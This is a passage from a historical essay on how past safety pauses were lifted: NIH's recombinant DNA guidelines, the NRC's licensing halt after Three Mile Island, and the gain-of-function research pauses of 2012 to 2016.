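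This conclusion rested mainly on what virologists knew about how infection works. A virus has a protein coat that gets its DNA into an animal's cells, and viral DNA inside a bacterium has no such coat. That is a good argument, and the polyoma results later broadly supported it. But in January 1978 the polyoma experiment, which could have contradicted it, was still held up in court.

### How NIH loosened the rules

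In the 1976 guidelines, NIH promised frequent revision but set out no procedure for it. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months but then stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The committee began work on a new version in January 1977. NIH published one proposal that September and another in July 1978, which, with its supporting documents, filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*. NIH mailed the second proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses, and took part in another public hearing before the new rules came into force on 2 January 1979.

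These rules lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some. They also gave the public a larger part in the process. The national committee, which had begun with 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

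The most useful change was a standing procedure for amending the guidelines. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee would discuss it in public and vote, and a named official would then decide. Talbot reports that NIH amended the guidelines about every three months from then until August 1982.

| In force | Change | What it rested on |
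|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most work in K-12 | The Falmouth consensus |
| January 1979 | Lower containment for viral DNA | The judgment of the virologists at Ascot |
| January 1979 | Exemptions for the experiments that seemed least hazardous | Expert judgment, helped by the fact that some species already swap DNA in nature |
| January 1979 | More public members and a procedure for amendments | Complaints about the process, with no finding about the hazard |
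| January 1980 | Most work in K-12 moved to the lowest containment level | Falmouth, the polyoma results and several years without a known accident |
| By August 1982 | More exemptions and fewer approvals in advance | Partly NIH's later risk experiments, and further experience |

The January 1980 change began as a proposal to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines, made in 1979 by Rowe, who was running the polyoma study, and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist. The committee voted for an exemption in September, the same month NIH issued its final plan for a risk assessment program. At least one critic urged Fredrickson to reconsider, arguing that many of the questions posed at Falmouth were still unanswered and that the results so far were far from clear-cut. NIH instead kept the experiments under the guidelines, at the lowest level of containment. A biologist copying random fragments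 of chicken DNA had needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened host in 1976, but could now use ordinary K-12 at an ordinary bench.

As the rules loosened, the committee still scrutinized proposals and NIH still enforced the rules that remained. The 1978 revision required NIH's approval for certain experiments in volumes above 10 liters. This check was sensible because a very small chance of harm per bacterium adds up when a manufacturer grows trillions. No law required companies to seek approval, but they submitted their plans for making insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH approved them after review. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization. NIH investigated, found that he had broken both the guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects, and imposed penalties that affected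 his grants for several years.

### Susan Wright's case against the official story

The historian Susan Wright rejects the account given so far, in which experts learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared and NIH adjusted its rules to match. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that social interests settled the issues in both the United States and Britain, and that nobody had resolved the technical problems. She includes the interests of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and the scientists themselves.

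Her book-length version, *Molecular Politics* (1994), treats the Falmouth and Ascot meetings as part of an effort to defuse a controversy. She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not determine the right policy. The comparison with Britain supports her argument. Trade unions had seats on the British review body, and British policy stayed different from American policy until 1978, when worries about international competition overcame the unions' reservations and the two countries' policies became similar again. If the evidence alone had set the rules, representing laboratory workers on the review body should have made little difference.

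Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some with heavy penalties. In February, NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages of the proposed legislation, and Fredrickson records that scientists and their organizations were soon making strong appeals to Congress. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. The Falmouth meeting took place during this lobbying, and its conclusion gave opponents of legislation the argument they needed.

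Private letters show how closely some of the scientists tied their public statements to the fate of the bills. On 13 September 1977, Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans, another signer of the 1974 letter, four drafts of a joint public letter about recombinant DNA. Berg had heard that day that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing his bill. He wrote that if a National Academy of Sciences committee could also be brought to oppose legislation, "the matter might die and our public statement would be unnecessary". The following February, Nathans (1978) agreed that it was time to publish a letter and mentioned that two congressmen had just drafted a new bill. He also questioned the accuracy of one of the draft's claims about scientific progress and suggested leaving out a reference to public anxiety.

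These letters are good evidence about timing, since they show that Berg would have been content to say nothing in public if the threat of legislation had gone away. They are much weaker evidence that he did not believe what he was proposing to say, because an honest scientist who had come to think the danger small would also have had good reason to say so while Congress was considering a law.

The most damaging charge concerns the polyoma test. An essay in Grist describes a transcript that Wright found of the 1976 NIH meeting where virologists planned the test. Some recognized that using bacteria likely to thrive in the animals would be more scientific, but worried about how a bad result would look. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology, and I think we have to consider both," one said. The group chose weakened bacteria. According to the essay, even these gave some animals tumors,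 and the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

The last claim is at best misleading, since *Science* published the team's tumor tests in hamsters in September 1979. The objection to the choice of bacteria is harder to dismiss. The guidelines allowed tumor virus DNA only in a weakened host, so testing one was reasonable for deciding whether to keep those rules. But NIH then relaxed them, and a test with weakened bacteria provides less evidence that work in ordinary K-12 is safe, and even less that nothing would happen if the genes reached a strain that normally lives in the gut. According to Grist, speakers at a 1979 NIH press conference called the research "perfectly safe", which was more than such a test could show.

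### The reply from the people who ran the process

Fredrickson and Talbot do not deny that politics surrounded the revisions. Fredrickson complains about it at length, but in his telling it mostly slowed the revisions down. He suggests that once NIH had the advice on infection that the first drafters lacked, the rules were plainly too strict, and that lawyers, environmental groups and the department above NIH then delayed the changes. Talbot says several lines of scientific data indicated that people had at first overestimated the hazards.

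LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, makes a similar case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together delayed the research by two or three years at most. In defense of the process, he notes that several industrialized countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, as would be expected if they were looking at the same evidence. But countries afraid of losing an industry to each other would also relax their rules at about the same time, so the timing does not help decide between his view and Wright's.

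Researchers had already presented the feeding studies of K-12 at Asilomar in February 1975, two years before the first of the bills that scientists lobbied against, so a wish to avoid legislation cannot explain those results. The evidence for relaxing the rules on ordinary K-12 experiments was therefore fairly strong, whatever else supporters of the change wanted. Wright's argument is stronger against the decision on viruses, because the experts reached their conclusion before the main experiment had produced results, and many of them stood to gain from looser rules. They appear to have been right, but NIH acted before it had the result that would have shown this.

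Her argument also explains how far and how fast the rules were relaxed after 1979, which the evidence does not. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, chose to relax the rules further but keep the committee. Nobody had run an experiment to test whether a committee was still necessary. The committee proved useful for another reason in the mid-1980s, when it agreed to review proposals to put genes into patients and its working group wrote guidelines for judging them.

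### The risk taken in the meantime

If the 1974 moratorium had lasted until someone tested tumor virus DNA in an animal, it would have run for more than four and a half years instead of seven months. An exception for risk experiments and pressure from thousands of impatient biologists might have shortened it. But the lawsuit against the polyoma study suggests that even an exception would have met resistance, and NIH would have had to learn about the hosts and vectors with far fewer people working on them.

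When scientists resumed the research in 1975, they accepted a risk they could not estimate, partly on behalf of technicians and neighbors who had not been asked. The guidelines limited that risk where it looked greatest, as in work with tumor virus DNA. They did less to limit it in the far more numerous experiments with DNA that seemed harmless, and they did not bind private companies.

Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories and that nobody had demonstrated any hazard. This is strong evidence against harms that appear quickly, such as an outbreak of infection among laboratory staff. It is weaker evidence about cancer, which can take decades to appear and would be hard to trace to a bacterium swallowed in 1977. Revising rules every three months lets regulators respond to an outbreak. For cancer, NIH had to rely on what it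 knew about K-12 and on a few experiments with mice and hamsters, because the rules would have been gone for years by the time any human cases appeared.

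## Reactor licensing after Three Mile Island

The NRC stopped licensing reactors after an accident, so investigators could examine the damaged plant and learn a good deal about the causes during the pause. By contrast, the scientists who stopped recombinant DNA work were worried about something that had never happened.

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 failed and the reactor shut itself down. Coolant then escaped through the stuck relief valve. According to the NRC, no instrument showed how much water covered the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The staff judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, but that level stayed high while the core lost water. They cut back the emergency cooling to keep the tank from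 filling completely.

Regulators had judged reactors largely by whether the cooling system could survive the rupture of its largest pipe. At Three Mile Island's Unit 2, a much smaller leak did more damage to the fuel than the rules allowed for that rupture. Regulators had also paid far more attention to equipment than to the people running it, but in this accident the operators turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. The accident also produced far more hydrogen than regulators had planned for. The metal tubes that hold reactor fuel produce hydrogen when they get hot enough to react with steam. NRC rules had assumed that no more than about 5 percent of the metal would react, but nearly half did. That afternoon the hydrogen burned inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch, which the building withstood.

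### When the halt began

On the day after the accident, William Lochstet of State College, Pennsylvania, petitioned for a much wider halt than the one that followed. The NRC later circulated his petition in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979), which was not an order despite its title. Lochstet argued that every pressurized water reactor, the type used at Three Mile Island, was licensed on the basis of analyses showing that the fuel would survive a large pipe rupture. Because a lesser event had now melted some of the fuel, he argued, the analyses were invalid and the NRC should suspend or revoke the licenses that relied on them.

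The argument was good, and Lochstet was right about the melting, which took others years to confirm. But the calculations assumed that the emergency cooling would keep running, and the operators had throttled it. The accident proved that a plant could satisfy the calculations and still melt its fuel if the operators misread what was happening, but it did not prove that the calculations were wrong about the equipment.

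The NRC set new requirements for operating reactors, mostly in the summer of 1979, and let most of those reactors keep running while finished new ones waited for licenses. This difference in treatment is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, since an old reactor with poorly trained operators was no safer than a new one. But shutting down the existing plants would have cut the electricity supply immediately.

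Reactor licensing stopped in practice after the accident on 28 March 1979, although no order declared a general halt that day. License dates do not show exactly when the halt began. An NRC list of reactors still licensed in September 2024 shows three with full-power licenses from 1978, none from 1979, and then North Anna 2 and Sequoyah 1 in 1980, so the gap includes nearly three months before the accident. The commissioners made the halt a matter of policy in autumn 1979. In November they suspended the rule that had let decisions by the NRC's licensing boards take effect immediately, so no new license could take effect until the commissioners had reviewed it themselves.

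In its reply to a letter of 3 December 1979, the NRC said it had stopped licensing until it could develop criteria for improved safety. Read literally, this condition allowed the NRC to resume licensing once it had written the criteria, even if no plant had yet satisfied them. The reply came a little late to be ideal evidence, because three units already had permission to begin low-power testing. But it agrees with Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), which describes a suspension that was to last until the NRC had explored the lessons of the accident and developed plans for reform. Walker was the NRC's historian, though he says the agency placed no restrictions on him. Neither account makes resumption depend on a finding about how likely another meltdown was.

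On 7 December 1979, President Carter supported the suspension but urged the NRC to end its "pause" within six months. His advisers expected utilities to complete 38 new plants by the end of 1982, and oil prices had been rising. They also worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown would use antinuclear feeling against Carter in the 1980 election. Carter could not order the NRC to issue licenses, but after his statement, further delay would have been politically damaging.

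### The construction moratorium that failed

Carter had appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It took more than 150 depositions and reported on 30 October 1979. It found that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor if people had made fewer mistakes. The worst mistakes were made well before 28 March. In 1977 a similar sequence of events had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The same year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how the pressurizer's water level could mislead operators about the core. Both the NRC and Babcock and Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had received the draft, but neither had acted on it.

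According to Walker, the Kemeny Commission seriously considered calling for a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. Critics of nuclear power were disappointed, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said the commission's report had "no teeth".

The commission instead recommended that the NRC attach conditions to each new permit or license. Before issuing one, the agency was to consider which safety improvements the plant needed, review whether the owner was competent to run it and train its staff, and require approved state and local emergency plans. These conditions could have been the terms for ending a moratorium. Because there was no moratorium, a utility that met them could go ahead at once, and nobody had to decide when the whole industry was ready.

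The vote probably made little difference to how many plants utilities built. Utilities already faced weak demand, high interest rates and large cost overruns, and by early 1985 they had canceled 28 plants. The NRC issued rules for the pending construction applications in January 1982, but the applicants gave up their projects. In Beauchamp's terms, the pause on construction permits ended by "natural death." The rest of this account covers operating licenses, which utilities with finished reactors badly wanted.

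### How licensing resumed

The NRC restarted operating licenses in stages, and some of them came in a surprising order.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1979 | An NRC task force recommends a first set of urgent, narrow changes |
| 29 February 1980 | Sequoyah 1, in Tennessee, receives a low-power license |
| April 1980 | North Anna 2, in Virginia, and Salem 2, in New Jersey, receive theirs |
| May 1980 | The NRC publishes its Action Plan, NUREG-0660 |
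| June 1980 | The NRC publishes its list of requirements for new operating licenses, NUREG-0694 |
| August 1980 | The NRC issues its emergency planning rule, and North Anna 2 receives a full-power license |
| September 1980 | Sequoyah 1 receives a full-power license |
| November 1980 | The NRC publishes a fuller and clearer statement of the requirements, NUREG-0737 |

A low-power license allowed a plant to run at up to 5 percent of its capacity. A reactor that has only run at low power contains much less radioactive material than one at full power and produces much less heat after it shuts down, so operators had more time to correct a mistake and any release would have been smaller. Low-power testing also gave new crews practice on a real reactor. Issuing these licenses was a sensible first step, but the NRC took it before publishing the Action Plan.

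The Action Plan was a long program of changes and studies that drew on the investigations. A utility could not tell from it alone which items it had to finish before its reactor could start. The June list specified those items, and it appeared almost exactly when Carter's six months ran out. At a commission meeting in 1980, a member of the NRC staff told the commissioners that they had now determined the "necessary and sufficient" requirements for operating licenses. These included the June list and other requirements with later deadlines, so a plant could start up before completing some of the improvements. The staff member then discussed what the agency should require before it resumed reviewing construction permits.

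The pause arguably ended in February, when the NRC allowed the first new reactor to start. August is the better date for full operation, because only then could a new plant produce the amounts of heat and radioactive material that made the accident dangerous. The NRC had not issued its fuller statement of requirements by either date.

### What plants had to change

Some of the requirements concerned hardware. The July 1979 task force wanted control rooms to have instruments that directly showed the relief valve's position and the coolant level in the core. The NRC also required better radiation monitoring and control of hydrogen. An inspector can easily check whether such instruments work.

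The NRC set stricter licensing requirements for senior operators, called for more simulator practice and took a larger role in monitoring examinations. It also told utilities to define responsibilities in the control room. These changes addressed the investigators' findings more directly than any of the hardware changes did, but they were harder to verify, because an operator can pass an examination and still freeze during an emergency. The NRC continued to debate how much education to require and how to judge a plant's management.

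The NRC set emergency planning requirements through formal rule making. It settled on a zone of about 10 miles around each plant, where people might be exposed to radiation directly, and another of about 50 miles, where food might become contaminated. Its August 1980 rule barred new operating licenses for plants without a satisfactory emergency plan. Since the NRC could not force a state or county to write one, the industry complained that local governments had acquired a veto. In July 1979, the Senate had voted narrowly three times against letting the NRC write plans for states that refused.

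The NRC left other questions for further study, including how small leaks develop into serious accidents, how much hydrogen badly damaged fuel produces, what a severe accident does to the equipment needed to control it, and how people behave in control rooms. None of this research had to be finished before a reactor could start.

### Hydrogen at Sequoyah

At Sequoyah, the NRC had to decide whether a plant could run at full power while one of these questions was still open. The containment at Three Mile Island survived the hydrogen burn because it was large and strong, with a design pressure of about 60 pounds per square inch. Sequoyah had an ice condenser containment, which holds thousands of baskets of ice to cool and condense escaping steam. The ice let engineers make the building smaller and weaker, with a design pressure of only about 12 pounds per square inch. The pressure from a burn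 like the one in Unit 2 would have far exceeded that. Buildings can usually withstand more than their design pressure, so the containment might have held, but no one could be sure.

One option was to keep Sequoyah closed until researchers understood hydrogen burns, which could have taken years. Another was to fill the containment with nitrogen so that nothing could burn, but workers needed to go inside to maintain the ice. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), proposed igniters, glow plugs of the kind used to start diesel engines. They would burn the hydrogen in small amounts as it appeared, before enough built up for a large burn.

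The full-power license of September 1980 set three conditions for running the plant with the igniters. By the end of January 1981, TVA had to show the NRC staff, through tests and analysis, that the interim system gave reasonable assurance against a breach of the containment. The plant could not operate beyond the end of January 1982 unless the commissioners confirmed that it had an adequate system with adequate safety margins. In the meantime, TVA had to continue its hydrogen research and report on it quarterly.

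The igniters were an added safeguard, but they needed electric power, so a blackout could disable them. Researchers also still had to find out whether repeated small burns would damage equipment inside the building.

These conditions were stricter than a promise to study the problem, because permission to operate depended on the results. If TVA failed to produce them, it would have to ask for an extension, and the NRC would not have to initiate the closure of a running plant. The NRC could still grant extensions indefinitely, so the deadline depended on the commissioners' willingness to enforce it, but the conditions gave TVA a strong reason to finish the research.

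### What the NRC settled later

When the NRC licensed North Anna 2 for full power in 1980, nobody had seen inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. A few days after the accident, the agency had estimated that 2 to 15 percent of the core was damaged and that melting of the fuel was "insignificant". Later analyses suggested worse damage, but no camera entered the core until July 1982. Large parts of the core had melted. The commissioners therefore relied on an account that greatly understated the severity of the accident. They also lacked the reassuring evidence that the containment had withstood this more severe accident.

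The NRC issued its hydrogen rules in stages. In December 1981 it required owners of certain boiling water reactors with smaller containments to fill the containments with an inert gas. In January 1985 it required owners of ice condenser plants like Sequoyah, and of plants with one other containment type, to be able to control the hydrogen produced if three quarters of the metal around the fuel reacted. The 1985 rule came more than four years after Sequoyah received its full-power license.

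The NRC took about as long to address the general question of severe accidents. In a policy statement of August 1985, the commissioners concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public, but they also planned to have each plant examined for its specific weaknesses. In 1988 they asked utilities to begin those examinations. They had adopted safety goals in 1986 that stated how much risk from a nuclear plant was acceptable. So for the first six years after the pause, the NRC licensed reactors without an agreed standard of how safe they should be.

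Work on the Action Plan continued long after the pause. The NRC lists a ten-year review of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations and a report on how far licensed plants had met the plan's requirements, the first volume of which came out in 1991. Counting completed items would be a poor measure of safety, because it would give a missing valve indicator the same weight as a missing study of legal powers. One item was such a study, of whether the accident called for new legislation. According to the NRC's *Task V.E*, in or after 2011, more than thirty years after writing the plan, the agency decided not to pursue the study and closed the item by reclassifying it as not a safety issue.

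### What ended the pause

Under its written terms, the halt would end once the NRC settled on a set of criteria, and the NRC said it was resuming licensing because it had done so. On paper, both the condition and the reason were procedural. The president's deadline encouraged the agency to settle on the criteria quickly.

Between March 1979 and August 1980, people learned why the operators had misread the accident, how poor their training had been, and that warnings had gone astray inside the NRC and the industry. These findings count as new safety evidence, but most of them suggested that other plants had the same problems. The NRC therefore could not have used them as proof that the danger was small, and instead used them to decide what to require.

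This makes the counterfactual check harder to apply. If the investigators had found the causes but the NRC had not agreed on requirements, licensing would almost certainly not have resumed, since the commissioners had made it conditional on criteria. The agency could also have written some requirements without the investigations, but they would have been worse, and the commissioners might not have dared to rely on them. Most likely, a procedure ended the pause, and the NRC needed evidence about the causes of the accident to write it. The NRC did not need to know how likely or severe the next accident would be, and it still did not know when the pause ended.

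### Unit 1 stayed shut until 1985

The other reactor at Three Mile Island was shut down for refueling on the day of the accident and was undamaged. On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered it to stay shut until there was assurance that it could operate safely. In August the agency set up a licensing board to hold hearings on that question, especially whether the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), had the management, money and technical resources to run the plant.

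The most detailed account of what followed is the *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*. Despite its title, it appears to be the work of TMI Alert, a local group that opposed the restart and took part in the hearings. It is useful for dates and votes, but its descriptions need more caution. For instance, it describes large amounts of radiation escaping into the community, which contradicts the official investigations' conclusions.

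The main hearings ran from October 1980 to July 1981. If the board's work had ended there, Unit 1 might have restarted about a year after North Anna 2. But the board reopened the case in October 1981 because of allegations that operators had cheated on their licensing examinations. That winter GPU discovered damage to more than 29,000 tubes in the plant's steam generators. A former operator had also told NRC investigators in May 1979 that Metropolitan Edison, the GPU subsidiary that ran Unit 2, had falsified its measurements of coolant leaks before the accident. The company was indicted in 1983 and settled the case the following year, pleading guilty to one count and no contest to six others.

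Some of the delay had less to do with the plant's condition. In January 1982 a federal appeals court blocked a restart until the NRC had studied the psychological stress it might cause. In a nonbinding vote that May, residents of three nearby counties opposed the restart by two to one. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision in April 1983. The NRC staff withdrew its support for GPU's management in May 1983 and restored it in July 1984. On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to let the plant restart, and it restarted that October, more than six years after the shutdown order.

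When the staff renewed its support, the NRC concluded that as of 1981 GPU "had not yet met the standard of reasonable assurance". This is strong evidence that the longer halt was worthwhile, because the agency needed further inquiry to conclude that the owner had not been fit to run the plant when the main hearings closed. A general list of requirements would have been a poor way to find out that operators had copied each other's answers or that a company had invented its leak readings.

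The hearings examined whether one company could run one reactor. They still left open how often reactors in general were likely to melt down, the kind of answer Lochstet's petition had called for. The critics were also dissatisfied. In January 1984 the commissioners had voted 3 to 2 to separate the question of GPU's integrity from the restart, and the restart went ahead over local opposition. On the day of the 1985 vote, 79 residents were arrested at the plant's gate.

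### Did licensing resume too early?

In the NRC's defense, its changes to training and instruments addressed the known causes of the accident. Waiting for the research on melted fuel would probably have added less safety than those changes did. The industry also had its own reason to improve, because one more accident could have ruined every utility with a reactor. In January 1980 it opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and pressured the executives of those that performed badly.

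Walker reports that several measures of safety improved steadily after the mid-1980s, including emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation. The accident at Three Mile Island is still the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant. Roughly a hundred reactors have run for about four decades since, or some 4,000 reactor-years, without a meltdown. If meltdowns happened once in every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent, so the actual rate has probably been lower. This record is good evidence that the plants became reasonably safe, but weaker evidence that they were safe enough in August 1980, before much of the improvement.

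The critics' best argument is that the NRC resumed licensing reactors after two inquiries had found it unfit, and that it judged for itself whether its reforms were sufficient. The Kemeny Commission had concluded that the NRC, "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes", could not provide an acceptable level of safety, and wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. A separate inquiry, paid for by the NRC and led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached much the same conclusion in January 1980. Carter strengthened the chairman's powers and appointed a new chairman, but kept the commission. The NRC began licensing reactors again a month after Rogovin's report.

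The NRC made substantial changes. It stationed inspectors at the plants and created an office to study operating experience so that another incident like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed. In 1987, after learning that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, it closed the plant for two years. The agency was evidently willing to use its powers by then, but the episode also showed that better rules on training had not reached every control room operator eight years after the accident.

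On balance, the NRC acted reasonably in restarting licensing in stages with the known causes of the accident addressed, and Sequoyah's dated conditions were a good way to handle what was still unknown. The decision is harder to defend where it depended on the quality of a plant's owner. The NRC licensed North Anna 2 less than 17 months after the accident, but took more than three times as long to decide whether it could trust GPU with Unit 1. Other owners may have deserved more trust, but none had to show it through such a long inquiry.

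## Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2017: two pauses and how they were lifted

The dispute over gain-of-function research began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The teams wanted to learn what it would take for the virus to spread among mammals. Others feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the results to make a weapon.

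The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it made a non-binding recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details. At a World Health Organization meeting the following February, experts saw additional non-public data. The researchers clarified important points and then revised their papers. NSABB (2012) reviewed the new versions at the end of March and recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out within three months.

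### The researchers' own pause

In January 2012, during the dispute over publication, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), they agreed not to try to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals or to experiment with live versions that already spread between ferrets. They wanted time "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges that stem from the work". They did not say what would count as a solution, so the only definite condition for ending the pause was the date. When the 60 days were up, they extended it.

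The researchers ended the pause a year after it began, in a letter that *Science* and *Nature* published on 23 January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), a news report from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, gives their reasons. The pause had let them explain the public health benefits of the research and describe the systems protecting laboratory staff and the public. It had also let governments and other organizations review their policies. The 40 signers wrote that these aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". None of their reasons was a finding about how dangerous the altered viruses were.

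The signers supported resuming work only in countries that had dealt with the safety issues. Fouchier, Kawaoka and a third signer told reporters that the Netherlands and China were ready, while Japan and the United States were still reviewing their rules. The American delay mattered because NIH had funded both disputed studies. Fouchier planned to restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund within weeks, but Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier said the group went ahead without waiting for the United States because nobody knew how long that would take.

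The pause ended for some laboratories and continued for others, depending on whether their governments and funders had finished writing rules. All of them had the same scientific evidence, which suggests that the pause ended on procedure, though the procedure was loose. The people who wanted to resume also decided whether the pause had met its aims. And since the halt was voluntary and already ten months past its planned end, they might well have ended it soon even if fewer countries had been ready.

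The data that experts saw in February 2012 are the best candidate for new safety evidence. They came before NSABB changed its advice on publication, so they may have lowered its members' estimate of the danger of misuse. But the pause lasted another eleven months, and the researchers did not cite them as a reason for ending it.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature*'s editors were more sympathetic to the researchers and thought the year had brought useful scrutiny, but they also regretted the lack of a formal, quantitative risk assessment like those common in the nuclear industry. "The concerns I had 6 months ago I still have today," said Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who directs the Minnesota center. He trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka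 to do the work safely, but worried about less careful laboratories and about details reaching people who wanted to do harm.

### The American rules of February 2013

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), of which NIH is part, issued its framework on 21 February 2013, four weeks after the letter. NIH had discussed a draft with influenza researchers at a workshop in December, and the researchers had cited that workshop as one reason to resume.

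The framework applied to proposals for research that officials could reasonably expect to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets. To receive HHS funding, a proposal had to meet seven criteria. The virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and the research question had to matter for public health and have no safer feasible way to answer it. The researchers had to be able to manage both the safety risks and the security risks, and they were expected to share the results. The funding also had to allow for oversight. Officials above the funding agency reviewed each proposal and could block it.

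Epstein considers the first criterion the most important. If nature would never produce a virus, knowing how to fight it has little value, and the only way it could cause a pandemic is by escaping from the laboratory that made it. The criterion is sensible, but reviewers could apply all seven without estimating how likely an escape was. The instruction to consider whether the risks outweighed the benefits was in the explanatory text, not in the criteria.

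In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China. It covered no other viruses.

### Two groups of scientists, two positions

The settlement lasted about 20 months. In 2014 American federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they were evidence about one part of its risk, because they suggested that even leading laboratories made mistakes that could let a dangerous strain escape.

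On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), whose 18 original signers included Ebright, Osterholm and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, proposed an exit condition based on evidence. They wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" had covered the risks, the benefits and the ways to reduce risk, and had compared the work with safer experiments.

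This condition required an assessment but did not specify what the assessment had to find. The signers wrote that the benefits of any experiment should outweigh its risks, so they presumably expected a bad result to prevent some work from resuming. They did not say how bad the result had to be or who would judge whether an assessment was credible. They also disagreed about whether they had called for a halt. Two of them wrote in a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that they had never supported a moratorium. One of the two, Michael Imperiale, had also signed the opposing statement.

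That statement came two weeks later from a group called Scientists for Science, whose 36 initial signers included Fouchier and Kawaoka. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that they were confident researchers could work safely with dangerous pathogens. They thought well-run laboratories and trained staff protected the public better than limits on the types of experiments. They also pointed out that rules already covered this work, whereas no rules covered recombinant DNA research when scientists met at Asilomar. They doubted that the assessment the other group wanted could be done accurately, warning that "risk-benefit analyses are difficult to assess accurately" because research results are often unexpected and accumulate slowly.

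They were right that the risk is hard to calculate accurately, as the government's own analysis would confirm. But this weakens their position as well as the other group's. Without an accurate calculation, confidence that the work is safe has to rest on experience and judgment, and the accidents that summer had just damaged trust in both.

### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led the government to adopt a new policy on gain-of-function research (U.S. Government, 2014).

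Under this condition, the government had to evaluate risks and benefits and then adopt a policy, but it could resume funding whatever the evaluation found. The government was also responsible both for meeting the condition and for declaring it met. The pause lasted 38 months, although officials had expected to finish "in less than one year". They had allowed six months for NSABB to deliberate and make recommendations, and three for the government to turn them into a policy.

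In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said NIH had identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Researchers on government contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants could choose whether to. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and officials exempted a few studies by the end of the year. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), scientists could still apply for grants and reviewers scored their proposals as usual, but NIH would not release the money for experiments under the pause.

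### What the risk analysis measured

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. NSABB first had to advise on how to do the assessment. It approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) on 5 May 2015, after the six months allotted for the whole deliberation had run out. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that Gryphon's contract was worth $1.1 million and that its December 2015 draft ran to 1,001 pages. Gryphon's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) describes the four parts of the work, which covered laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

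The analysts calculated accident risk by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the resulting outbreak would escape local control, and the harm a pandemic would do. They estimated the first chance with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the smaller failures behind it, and used epidemic models for the rest. They then compared the risks for natural and modified strains. The project's head presented the results to NSABB on 7 January 2016.

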